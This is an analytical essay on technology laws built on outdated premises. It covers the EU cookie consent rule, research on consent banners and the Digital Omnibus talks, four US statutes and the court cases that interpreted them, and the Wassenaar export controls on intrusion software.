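The 2009 directive also had a recital on browsers. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain a law, and they aren't binding by themselves. This one allowed users to express consent through browser settings "where it is technically possible and effective". Thirteen governments that had voted for the law, which required consent, then stated that, in light of this recital, the amendment did not change the existing right to refuse.

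### Storage as a proxy for tracking

If Article 5(3) is meant to stop companies from tracking people across the web without their consent, storage on a device is a poor proxy for tracking. The rule covers a small website that uses its own cookie to count visitors, but not the matching that companies can do on their own servers using the email addresses people type into different sites. That matching is left to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018.

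National data protection authorities noticed early that the rule covered too much. In 2012 their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, concluded that cookies used only for a site's own anonymous statistics were unlikely to threaten privacy if the site took precautions. It still could not exempt them, because such statistics are not strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested. It suggested that lawmakers add an exemption the next time they revised the article. They have not yet done so, and the correction lag on this point is now 14 years.

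The directive's recitals support a different reading, in which storing data on a device without permission is itself the harm, not a proxy for it. They describe a person's device, and the information on it, as part of the user's private sphere, and list spyware and hidden identifiers among the things that can enter it without the user's knowledge. On this view, a website that writes to someone's phone without asking has already done something wrong, whatever happens next, just as a stranger who walks into a house has. The recitals also mention tracing "the activities of the user", so lawmakers seem to have wanted both to protect the device and to limit tracking. It is therefore hard to say that they were mistaken about where the harm arises. They chose a boundary that engineers and courts could locate, and accepted that it would not match tracking exactly.

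The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, argues that the boundary also still works for newer technology. Article 5(3) covers "information" and any device connected to a public network, without mentioning cookies or browsers. The Working Party concluded in 2014 that this wording covered fingerprinting, since a script that requests a list of fonts gains access to information on the device. The Board went further in its Guidelines 2/2023, completed in October 2024, which cover tracking pixels (invisible images that report when someone opens an email) and links with a unique number added to the address. When a company sends out such a link, the device holds the number temporarily and then returns it, which the Board considers both storage and access.

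Advertising groups objected that this reading would cover nearly all web traffic, because devices constantly send out information about themselves. The Board answered that the rule applies only when the company caused the device to send the information. Even so, the Board's broad reading of "access" extends the rule to newer tracking methods it would otherwise miss, and also to their harmless uses, because regulators cannot add exemptions.

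### Whether a choice on every site can inform anyone

The consent requirement depends on a more doubtful premise, that people who get a choice on each website will understand it and decide accordingly. There was already evidence against this when lawmakers adopted the text. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that an American would spend about 200 hours a year reading the privacy policy of every website they visited. That is impractical for most people, so their consent would depend on whatever short notice each site chose to write.

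Researchers began testing those notices after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and banners spread. *(Un)informed Consent* (Christine Utz, Martin Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on more than 80,000 visitors to a German online shop. The experiments varied the banner's position on the screen, the choices it offered, and its wording and highlighting. Visitors were most likely to respond to a notice in the lower left of the screen. More of them agreed to tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each purpose or company separately, and highlighting the "accept" button had a large effect. The paper estimates that if banners followed the GDPR strictly, with nothing ticked in advance and a separate choice for each purpose, fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies. That number is a poor measure of how many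 people object to tracking, because it comes from one website and people who ignore a banner may not care. The experiments do show that a banner's design greatly affects how visitors respond.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Midas Nouwens, Ilaria Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) studied banners made by the five most popular suppliers of consent software. The researchers could examine these banners on 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom. They checked three minimum conditions: visitors had to act to consent, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8 per cent of the sites met all three, and half had no button for refusing everything. The researchers also had 40 people browse with an extension that showed different banner designs. Removing the refusal button from the banner's first page raised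 consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but each person saw many banners, and the effect of removing the button was large.

A banner can also offer a proper choice without respecting it. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos studied sites that used a standard from IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising. Under this standard, the banner records the visitor's choice as a string of characters that advertising companies can read. The researchers found 1,426 such banners on the 28,257 European websites they visited, and compared the recorded string with what the visitor had done. On 141 sites the string recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and on 27 it recorded consent after the visitor had refused.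 Of the 560 sites they checked more closely, 54 per cent had at least one suspected violation.

Later studies covered far more sites and found similar problems. Ahmed Bouhoula, Karel Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, built a program that operates banners as a person would, and ran it on 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Among sites that let visitors refuse cookies, 65.4 per cent probably went on collecting their data after a refusal. The figure is uncertain because the researchers used software to infer each cookie's purpose, and that software makes some errors. Even if the true figure were much lower, many people's refusals would have had no effect.

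### Who is responsible for the banners

Defenders of the rule take these results as evidence against the industry. In the *Open Letter* of September 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb and 18 other organisations, companies and academics pointed out that EU law does not require banners. A website that does not track its users does not need one. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups that signed the letter, argues that the law already protects people and that the industry has made refusing "a maze of clicks". According to noyb's own figures, reported by the advertising trade news site PPC Land, misleading designs produce consent rates of up to 90 per cent, although only 3 to 10 per cent of users want to be tracked.

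Much of this is convincing. If only about one in nine banners met the law's minimum conditions, most of the banners that annoy people do not comply with it. Enforcement has also improved the banners. At the end of 2021 the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them. Google added a "reject all" button in Europe within months.

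Even a lawful banner interrupts the visitor, and someone who visits fifty sites in a week must answer fifty of them. Websites funded by advertising were always likely to ask for consent if asking could bring in more money than giving up tracking. A false belief about technology would not explain that, because it follows from companies' incentives under a law that lets them ask. Lawmakers did have a narrower misconception. They treated a click on each site as evidence of an informed decision, when it was already clear that people would not have time to inform themselves.

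### Browser settings

The 2009 recital on browsers offered a solution to this, since one setting could replace thousands of clicks. Browsers of the time let users accept or block cookies, but a cookie carries no label for its purpose, so a browser could not allow cookies that counted visitors and reject those that followed them. The Article 29 Working Party concluded in 2010 that ordinary browser settings did not express valid consent, because most browsers accepted all cookies by default and few people changed that. The recital was not false, because it applied only "where it is technically possible and effective", but that condition was almost never met.

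A browser can instead send a signal with each request and leave websites to act on it. From 2011 a working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the web's technical standards, tried to agree on such a signal, called Do Not Track. Browsers adopted it quickly, but it failed because no law required websites to follow it and most advertising companies ignored it. When Microsoft switched it on by default in 2012, advertisers could also argue that it no longer reflected a user's choice. The group closed in January 2019. California now requires websites to treat a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, as an instruction not to sell the user's data.

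Some browser makers restricted tracking cookies without waiting for the law to change. Firefox began blocking known third-party tracking cookies by default in 2019, and Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in 2020. Google promised to do the same in Chrome, the most widely used browser, but abandoned the plan in 2024. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so any rule that relies on browser makers relies partly on a company with a large financial stake in the outcome.

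### What kept the rule in place

Member states had until May 2011 to write the new Article 5(3) into their own laws, and the results varied. The British regulator announced in 2012 that visitors could consent by continuing to use a site. The Netherlands exempted cookies that measure how well a site works, provided they have little effect on privacy. Germany barely acted because its government considered an existing law sufficient. That law, however, let websites build profiles of users under pseudonyms until the users objected.

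The German position lasted until a dispute over an online lottery. Planet49, the company running it, had used a pre-ticked box to get players' consent to tracking cookies. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether this counted as consent. In October 2019 the Court ruled that it did not, because consent requires an action and users may simply have overlooked the ticked box. The Court added that Article 5(3) applies whether or not the stored information is personal data, and that websites must tell users how long cookies last and whether third parties can read them. Germany's new law on cookies took effect in December 2021, ten and a half years after the deadline.

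The Planet49 ruling corrected national laws that had departed from the directive, but it also made the directive's requirements harder to avoid. The judges could decide what consent means but not whether a separate choice on each site was a sensible way to protect people. The authorities' later guidance had the same limit. It made banners fairer by addressing colours, button labels and the number of clicks, but it still treated the banner as the normal way to comply.

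An industry grew up to supply software that shows the banner, records the visitor's answer and passes it to advertising companies. *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web* (Maximilian Hils, Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme, 2020) estimates from 161 million browser visits that the number of sites using such software doubled between June 2018 and June 2019, and doubled again the following year.

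This kind of industry can make a rule hard to change. Suppliers of consent software would lose business if users could set their choice once in their browser. Websites have already paid for the software and can point to it if a regulator asks, so a new system would bring new costs and legal risk. Advertising companies have built their systems to read the recorded answers. Each has a reason to prefer the existing rule to a better one, even if none would have designed it. *Digital Omnibus update*, which the supplier iubenda wrote for its customers, warned that a browser signal "could meaningfully shift the role" of such software and advised planning for it early. This confirms that suppliers have a commercial stake, but it's weak evidence that they decided whether the rule changed. Google, publishers and advertisers had far more money at risk.

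Studies disagree about how much tracking adds to advertising revenue. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020) found that in the United States, advertisements shown to people who had opted out of behavioural targeting earned about 52 per cent less than comparable advertisements. Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti (2019) found that one large American media company earned only about 4 per cent more when a user's cookie was available. The two studies measured different things in different parts of the market, but the wide gap between their results gives lawmakers little guidance and allows each side to cite a respectable figure.

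In January 2017 the Commission made the first attempt to replace the directive and its national versions entirely, by proposing an ePrivacy Regulation. It would have let websites count their own visitors without consent, as the Working Party had suggested five years earlier, and required browsers to offer a setting to block third-party cookies. Parliament adopted a stricter version that October. The national governments did not agree on their position until February 2021, and by then they had deleted the article on browsers. Negotiations failed, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The old directive stayed in force throughout, so the delay favoured those who found the existing rule acceptable.

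### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission tried again on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* lists fewer banners and central browser settings among the package's aims. The cookie rule would move into the GDPR wherever personal data are involved. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a briefing by the law firm Kennedys, Article 5(3) would no longer apply to an individual user if the information on the device led to the processing of personal data.

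A new Article 88a would replace it in those cases. Consent would remain the general rule, with four exemptions, including one for a site's own visitor counts. Users would be able to refuse with a single click, and the site would then have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose.

Article 88b, the more ambitious part, would have required websites to accept a choice that the user's browser sent automatically, once European standards bodies had written a format for it. All but the smaller browser makers would have had to build the function. Websites would have had two years from the law's entry into force, and browser makers four. News organisations and other media services would have been exempt because the Commission wanted to protect their advertising income, so even in the Commission's version, some of the web's heaviest users of advertising could have kept their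 banners.

In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the package. They opposed a narrower definition of personal data but, according to PPC Land, supported the browser signal as a step toward reducing consent fatigue.

The following month Implement Consulting Group published *Gone in one click*, a study Google had commissioned. It predicted that a browser signal would cut consent rates by at least 60 to 65 per cent and cost European businesses €40 billion to €50 billion a year in revenue from advertising. The consent prediction drew on the effects of Apple's 2021 requirement that apps ask before tracking people. One study of seven EU countries had found that the share of traffic companies could track fell by about 45 percentage points after that change. Implement considered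 even this a cautious guide, since Apple's users have to refuse app by app.

In reply, noyb called the numbers "completely far-fetched". Its main objection was that the study assumed a single switch that turned off personalised advertising everywhere, whereas the Commission's text would still let people consent to a particular site or purpose. This matters because Implement also put the cost of every further 1 per cent fall in consent at €600 million to €800 million, so the total would shrink in proportion if people used the signal more selectively. The estimate also covers only advertisers' losses. It leaves out the benefit to users who avoid unwanted tracking, and the fact that some of the sales won by targeted advertisements would otherwise have gone to other European companies.

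The study also supports its opponents in one respect, because if consent fell by 60 per cent or more once refusing became easy, many people who now click "accept" do not want what they are agreeing to. Nouwens and colleagues found roughly the same thing when they restored the refusal button.

Governments deleted the browser signal because they thought there was too little evidence, without settling the argument about the figures. The Commission had presented its amendments as technical and had not prepared an impact assessment, the study of likely effects that normally accompanies a major proposal. The Cypriot presidency, which chaired the Council's talks, removed the signal after the member states' ambassadors discussed it on 8 June 2026. In a note to the delegations, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the presidency cited insufficient evidence on economic effects and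 human rights, as well as technical challenges. It acknowledged that the signal was one of the parts of the package meant to make life simpler for users. The full draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also dropped Article 88a and put the cookie rule back into the ePrivacy Directive.

Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributed the deletion to intense lobbying, and noyb named Germany, France and Poland as the governments that had pushed for it. Both explanations can be true. The missing assessment was a real gap, and it also suited governments that opposed the signal for other reasons. The industry was divided too. A statement published by BSA, a software trade group, opposed a mandatory central signal, but it also opposed a return to the ePrivacy Directive and exemptions as narrow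 as the Council's. Privacy groups were equally selective. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) had welcomed the Council's removal of several of the Commission's other changes to the GDPR.

The governments took four more months to agree on the whole package. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, recounts that the ambassadors failed to adopt a text on 7 October and succeeded on 21 October, under the Irish presidency. The cookie provisions now differ from the Commission's in most respects:

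| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law containing the rule | GDPR, where personal data are involved | ePrivacy Directive |
| Purposes that need no consent | Four | Six |
| Condition for using an exemption | "Necessary" for the purpose | "Solely related to and strictly necessary for" it |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | Six months | Four months |
| Automatic browser signal | Websites must obey it, except media services | None |

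The two extra exemptions cover measuring media audiences and measuring contextual advertisements, which are matched to the page instead of the reader. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* that a site measuring such an advertisement could not use information about what the reader did on earlier visits or on other sites. The Council also kept the word "information" where the Commission had written "personal data", so the rule would still cover any storage on a device. The Council's text therefore corrects part of the over-inclusiveness that the Working Party described in 2012, but readers would still choose on each site whether to consent to other purposes.

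The three votes against it came from Germany, Austria and Estonia (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Among other things, the German government had wanted an impact assessment and a wait of three months instead of four. Every member state would have to amend its cookie law again.

The Council's position is not law, and negotiations can start only when Parliament has adopted its own. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported in October that the two members leading Parliament's work on the proposal, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, were going through more than 1,500 amendments. Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, wants substantial deregulation. Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027 and could still restore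 the browser signal. In December 2026, websites were still asking for consent under the 2009 wording.

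## Statutes written around one generation of devices, and how courts applied them

The judges in the Planet49 case could interpret the cookie rule but not replace it. American judges have faced the same limit with four federal statutes that Congress wrote around digital tape recorders, early email services, telemarketing machines and 1980s office computers.

### Digital tape and the hard drive

Congress based the royalty scheme in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 on a wrong forecast about digital tape. Music on ordinary cassettes picks up more hiss each time it is copied. Digital copies hardly degrade, and record companies feared that one disc could supply thousands of near-perfect copies. The Act therefore required makers of any "digital audio recording device" to pay royalties and to build in the Serial Copy Management System, which reads codes in a recording and lets people copy an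 original but not the copy.

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia brought out the Rio, a portable player the size of an audio cassette that held about an hour of music as MP3 files. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the big record companies, sued to stop its sale. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Diamond in June 1999. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, followed a set of nested definitions in the Act:

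- A digital audio recording device is a machine whose recording function serves mainly to copy a "digital musical recording" for private use.
- A digital musical recording is a physical object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them.
- An object that also holds computer programs does not count.

The Rio could copy only from a computer's hard drive. Because hard drives also hold programs, copying from one did not count as copying a musical recording under the Act.

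The record companies also argued that the Rio fell under the Act's provision for copies made "indirectly from a transmission", because someone could record a song off the radio, load it onto a computer and move it to the Rio. The court replied that this reading would restrict second-hand copies of a broadcast while leaving people free to record the broadcast itself. It took "indirectly" to mean copying a disc by recording a broadcast of it, which the Rio could not do.

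The trial judge had refused to exclude hard drives because any recorder could then escape the Act by passing music through a computer first. The appeals court conceded that this might be true but thought Congress had intended the loophole. A Senate report had explained that a typical personal computer would fall outside the Act because its recording function was mainly for data and programs.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* calls the exclusion of hard drives bizarre and blames Congress for defining its proxy too rigidly. But Congress may have left computers out deliberately, as part of a bargain. According to a footnote in the opinion, Diamond told the court, with a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations, that the computer industry would have fought the bill without the exclusion. The claim came from the side that benefited from the exclusion, and the court did not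 need to test it, but it fits the Senate report.

Putting the copy management system into the Rio would also have achieved nothing. MP3 files generally carried no codes for the system to read, and the technical rules required a device to mark such files as originals, which people could copy without limit. Moreover, the Rio as sold could not send its files to any other machine.

The definition is still law. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied it to car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive, and ruled that they too fell outside the Act because the drives held software.

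### Email left on a server

When Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, an email provider typically held a message only until the recipient's computer collected it. Storage was expensive, and few people kept years of email on a provider's computers. The Act required the government to get a warrant, for which it must show a judge probable cause, to read a message that had been in a provider's storage for 180 days or less. For older messages, it could use an administrative subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, or a court order that is easier to get than a warrant. Critics say this treated old mail as abandoned, while the House committee's report compared old mail to business records held by a third party. Either way, the premise became outdated once services such as Gmail, launched in 2004, gave people room to keep everything.

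The case that tested the Act began that same year. The government was investigating Steven Warshak for fraud over his company, which sold the "male enhancement" pill Enzyte. In October 2004 it asked his email provider, NuVox, to keep copies of all his future messages and not to tell him. It obtained the copies, about 27,000 emails in all, with a subpoena in January 2005 and a court order in May. Warshak learned of this a year later.

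His email worked much as Congress had pictured it in 1986. His computer apparently downloaded the messages, and NuVox would normally have deleted them afterward, so it had copies only because the government had asked for them. The first batch was at most about three months old. The government could still use a subpoena by relying on a part of the Act that gave weak protection to anything held by a "remote computing service", regardless of a message's age. That was a 1986 category for companies that rented out storage and processing.

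In December 2010 the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The judges compared email with letters and telephone calls. Police need a warrant to open a sealed letter in the post or listen in on a call, even though mail carriers could open the letter and the telephone company could listen to the call. The court reasoned that customers likewise keep their right to privacy in email that their provider is able to read. It declared the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional so far as the Act allowed the government to get such emails without a warrant. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010) highlighted this part of the ruling.

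The court still left the emails in evidence in Warshak's case because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith. It could have stopped there, but it decided the constitutional question because otherwise a statute could shield violations for ever. A panel of the same court had recognised his privacy interest in 2007, but the full court threw out that decision in 2008 because the dispute was not yet ripe.

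*Warshak* binds only the courts in the Sixth Circuit's four states, but large email providers began to demand warrants everywhere. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled reason to treat email differently after 180 days. In April 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for email of any age. When the bill reached the Senate, civil regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot obtain criminal warrants, wanted an exception, and some senators tried to attach wider surveillance powers. The sponsors set the bill aside. The House passed it again in 2017, without a recorded vote, but the Senate again did not act, so the 180-day line is still in the statute.

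### Machines that invent telephone numbers

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system". Congress defined this as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. Telemarketers' machines could generate random numbers or count upwards. The machines rang emergency lines by chance and could tie up every line in an office whose numbers ran in sequence.

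Telemarketers increasingly worked from lists of real customers instead, using predictive dialers, which call the next people on a list shortly before a salesperson becomes free. From 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, interpreted it to cover predictive dialers, and in 2015 the agency added equipment that could acquire the necessary functions later, for instance through new software. The federal appeals court in Washington set aside the 2015 reading in 2018 because it could have made every smartphone count as an autodialer. Later that year the Ninth Circuit adopted its own broad reading.

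The Supreme Court took up the question in a case about text messages. Facebook had sent Noah Duguid login alerts for an account he had never created, and he could not make them stop. Facebook's system dialled numbers from a database and did not generate any. The Ninth Circuit held that storing numbers and dialling them automatically was enough, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent in April 2021.

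The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) on the statute's grammar, according to the official summary. Duguid argued that "using a random or sequential number generator" described only the word "produce", so equipment that stored numbers in any way would qualify. The justices applied the phrase to "store" as well, as a reader normally would with two verbs that share an object. They added that Duguid's reading would make the statute cover virtually every modern mobile phone. The federal government supported Facebook and so did not defend the FCC's old approach.

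Duguid also argued that number generators were a "senescent technology". The Court replied that, whether or not this was so, it "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology". SCOTUSblog considered this perhaps the opinion's most important point, since it meant that Duguid's quarrel was with Congress. Two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Anna Eshoo, responded at once with a statement, reported by VOA, accusing the Court of letting companies "assault the public" with unwanted calls and texts. The Act still restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice.

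The definition fits the harm to emergency lines and office switchboards quite well, but it is too narrow to cover most of the calls that people find intrusive, which Congress also worried about in 1991. The justices accepted that Congress had this general concern but thought it had still chosen a precise definition.

### Permission to use a computer

Congress aimed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 at people who broke into computers, mainly those belonging to government bodies and banks. The Act punishes anyone who uses a computer without authorisation or "exceeds authorized access", which means using permitted access to get information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". In 1996 Congress extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which now includes practically every computer on the internet.

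When few people had permission to use a computer, having it was a reasonable sign that a user had done nothing wrong. Once computers became common, almost everyone had permission subject to conditions, set by an employer's policy or a website's terms of service, and almost everyone broke those conditions. Read literally, the Act could make it a crime for an employee to check social media at work. Prosecutors charged people for breaking a website's terms or using an employer's network for private purposes, and companies sued under the Act in workplace disputes.

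*The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that the main wording in force dates from 1996, when computers were no longer new. The over-inclusiveness is therefore at least partly a drafting failure that Congress could have noticed.

Appeals courts disagreed for years about what it means to exceed authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The case that settled the question concerned Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia who took money to search a licence-plate database, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) reports that the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person exceeds authorised access only by getting information from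 parts of the computer that are "off-limits to him", such as particular files, folders or databases, and not merely by having a bad motive.

The majority relied heavily on the word "so" in the definition, which it took to mean "by using a computer one is allowed to use". It also pointed out that the government's reading would make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* describes the ruling as a firm rejection of the Justice Department's position. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, compared the Act with ordinary property law, under which someone who borrows a thing for one purpose may not use it for another. He also objected that the majority had used modern habits to decide what Congress could plausibly have meant in the 1980s.

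The law professor Orin Kerr had argued for a narrow reading in 2003, so the correction took at least 18 years, if a court's interpretation counts as a correction. It was also incomplete, because the Court left open whether a file is off-limits only when a technical barrier such as a password protects it, or also when a written policy forbids opening it. If policies count, an employer may be able to recover some of the Act's old reach by rewording its rules.

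### What interpretation can repair

Judges are much better placed to fix a statute that covers too much than one that covers too little. In *Van Buren* the Court could narrow a phrase because its words allowed a narrower reading. In the Rio and Facebook cases the statute's words did not cover the new device, and covering it would have required a new definition. Similarly, a court can use a constitutional ruling to take away a power, as the Sixth Circuit did with warrantless access to email and a panel briefly did with the encryption licensing rules in Bernstein's case. It cannot write the replacement, such as a procedure for regulators that cannot seek warrants.

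Finnegan (2024), in *The Technology Canon*, argues that the usual methods of interpretation work badly with old technology statutes. Textualists look for what the words ordinarily meant when Congress passed them, and find little about things that did not yet exist. Judges who look for Congress's purpose have to guess what lawmakers would have thought of an invention they could not have foreseen. Finnegan suggests that judges ask which problem, or "mischief", prompted the statute. This would give courts a principled reason to confine a hacking law to conduct that resembles hacking. But the proposal applies only to a technology that "fairly falls within the scope" of the text, so it would not have helped Duguid or the record companies.

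Agencies once had more freedom than judges to apply old statutory terms to new technology, because courts deferred to them under the *Chevron* doctrine. From 2005 an agency could replace a court's reading of a statute unless the court had found the wording clear, so it could change its interpretation as the technology changed. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly one that it adopted early and has held consistently, so a new reading that corrects an outdated premise is likely to get less weight. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and courts must respect that choice.

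*Loper Bright* would probably not have changed any of the four cases. Judges never owed prosecutors deference on the meaning of a criminal statute, no agency's reading decided the Rio or Warshak cases, and the Supreme Court found the autodialer definition so clear that a broader reading would have failed even under *Chevron*. The decision instead affects future corrections. For example, the FCC had switched several times between two classifications of internet service under a 1996 statute. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit applied *Loper Bright*, chose one of the classifications itself and struck down the agency's latest rules.

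The Supreme Court went further on telephone calls in June 2025, when it held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act in private lawsuits. In February 2024 the FCC had announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Act. Most judges will probably agree because the word fits so well, but they now decide for themselves.

### The case for leaving technology to the courts

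Some scholars think Congress should seldom write such statutes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law, such as negligence, fraud, property and contract law, already covers most harm from new technology. Courts see actual disputes with known facts, whereas legislators have to guess. Legislators also depend on the companies they regulate for technical advice, and the rules they write are hard to change. Dickinson accepts that new technology sometimes needs new law, but wants such law to be rare, modest and general.

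One of Dickinson's examples is the elevator. Nineteenth-century courts applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, which did not depend on how the machine worked. Legislatures then added detailed rules, including a Minnesota law of 1901 that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But his footnotes also include a case in which general law worked less well. In 1895 Wisconsin's highest court dismissed an injured person's claim against an elevator manufacturer because the two had no contract with each other. American courts began to abandon that requirement only in 1916.

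The four statutes support his warning about detailed definitions. The two that described their machines most precisely, a tape recorder and a number generator, did not cover the machines that replaced them. His argument that courts adapt better is harder to test with these statutes, because judges in three of the cases had to apply the text and could not develop a general principle.

The exception is *Warshak*, in which the court applied the broad language of the Fourth Amendment by comparing email with letters and calls, much as Dickinson recommends. But the ruling came 24 years after the 1986 statute and is binding in only four states. In 1986 it was doubtful whether the Constitution protected messages held by another company. The statute, though flawed, required a warrant for recent email throughout those 24 years, so email users would have been worse off during that time if Congress had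 left the matter to the courts.

General law can also leave gaps that nobody has a reason to litigate. An unwanted call does too little harm to justify a lawsuit, so the 1991 Act lets recipients claim $500 for each unlawful call. In April 1986 a man calling himself Captain Midnight interrupted an HBO film on satellite television to protest against the channel's price. Finnegan recounts that prosecutors could charge him only with the minor offence of transmitting without a licence. Congress made interference with satellites a felony later that year, in the package that also contained the Stored Communications Act.

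Dickinson's main case study, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits his argument least well. It names no particular device, and "authorization" is the kind of flexible idea he wants courts to develop. Its general wording let it expand from bank computers to every telephone, and courts took decades to narrow it while people faced prosecution. Vague wording is especially risky in criminal law, where people must be able to tell in advance what is forbidden. In 1995, Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a general duty to drive reasonably. The state's highest court struck the rule down in 1998 because drivers could not know what speed it allowed.

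## Intrusion software: an export definition rewritten after public comment

Congress has not replaced the disputed wording in any of those four statutes, but export officials revised their controls on hacking software within four years of adopting them. The revision came after the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in 2015 and security engineers explained what its central definition covered.

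The definition came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states formed in 1996 to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms. Its members keep a common export control list and approve changes to it by consensus at a plenary meeting each December. In 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia, Turkey and almost every EU country, but not China, India or Brazil.

### The surveillance trade

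After the Arab Spring uprisings, campaigners showed that repressive governments had used Western surveillance software against dissidents. WTTL (2013), an export trade newsletter, traced the proposal for new controls to European members who had discovered that European firms supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with internet monitoring systems. The British and French governments negotiated two additions to the list in 2013, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. One covers equipment that monitors traffic across a network. The other concerns "intrusion software", which works on an individual computer or phone. Wolf (2016), then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified to Congress that the second entry was meant for the suppliers Hacking Team of Italy, Gamma/FinFisher of Germany and Vupen of France.

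The negotiators left intrusion software itself off the list because anyone with an infected phone could otherwise become an illegal exporter by forwarding an email. The list instead controls the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, which in export law includes technical information. The definition of intrusion software therefore determines which of these items need a licence, even though intrusion software itself does not.

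### The definition phrase by phrase

Software has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software:

- Someone has "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures.
- It extracts or alters data, or it modifies "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the computer will carry out instructions from outside.

Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely. One loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where to find them. Another, sandboxing, limits what a program can reach on the device.

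The first problem with the definition is the word "defeat". Engineers often have to repair a program on a server that cannot be switched off. If a countermeasure has scattered the program's parts in memory, their tools search for those parts. In July 2014, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina argued that a reasonable judge could call this defeating the countermeasure. Phone owners who remove a manufacturer's restrictions also bypass a sandbox, which is another countermeasure.

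The phrase about data excludes very little, since a backup program extracts data and a word processor alters it. The definition does not explain the remaining phrase, "standard execution path", which presumably means the order in which a computer would carry out a program's instructions if nothing interfered. Intruders often divert a program to instructions of their own, but engineers also divert programs. A debugger, the tool programmers use to find faults, stops a program at a chosen point by diverting it. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts parts of a running program by rewriting them in memory. Developers use it to monitor software and fix security holes, and malware authors use it too. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the execution path of the operating system.

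These examples come from the computer scientist Sergey Bratus and his co-authors. In October 2014 Bratus, Capelis and colleagues published a longer version, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, which compares such techniques to a carpenter's saws and hammers. The definition depended on a technical misconception, because its premise that diverting a program is a sign of intrusion was already false in 2013.

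The drafters had seen part of the problem and excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, programs for tracking lost equipment, and hypervisors, which let one machine run several virtual computers. Bratus and colleagues replied that the exclusions named finished products, while the definition described components. For example, code that stops a program at a chosen point might no longer be excluded if someone distributed it without the rest of the debugger.

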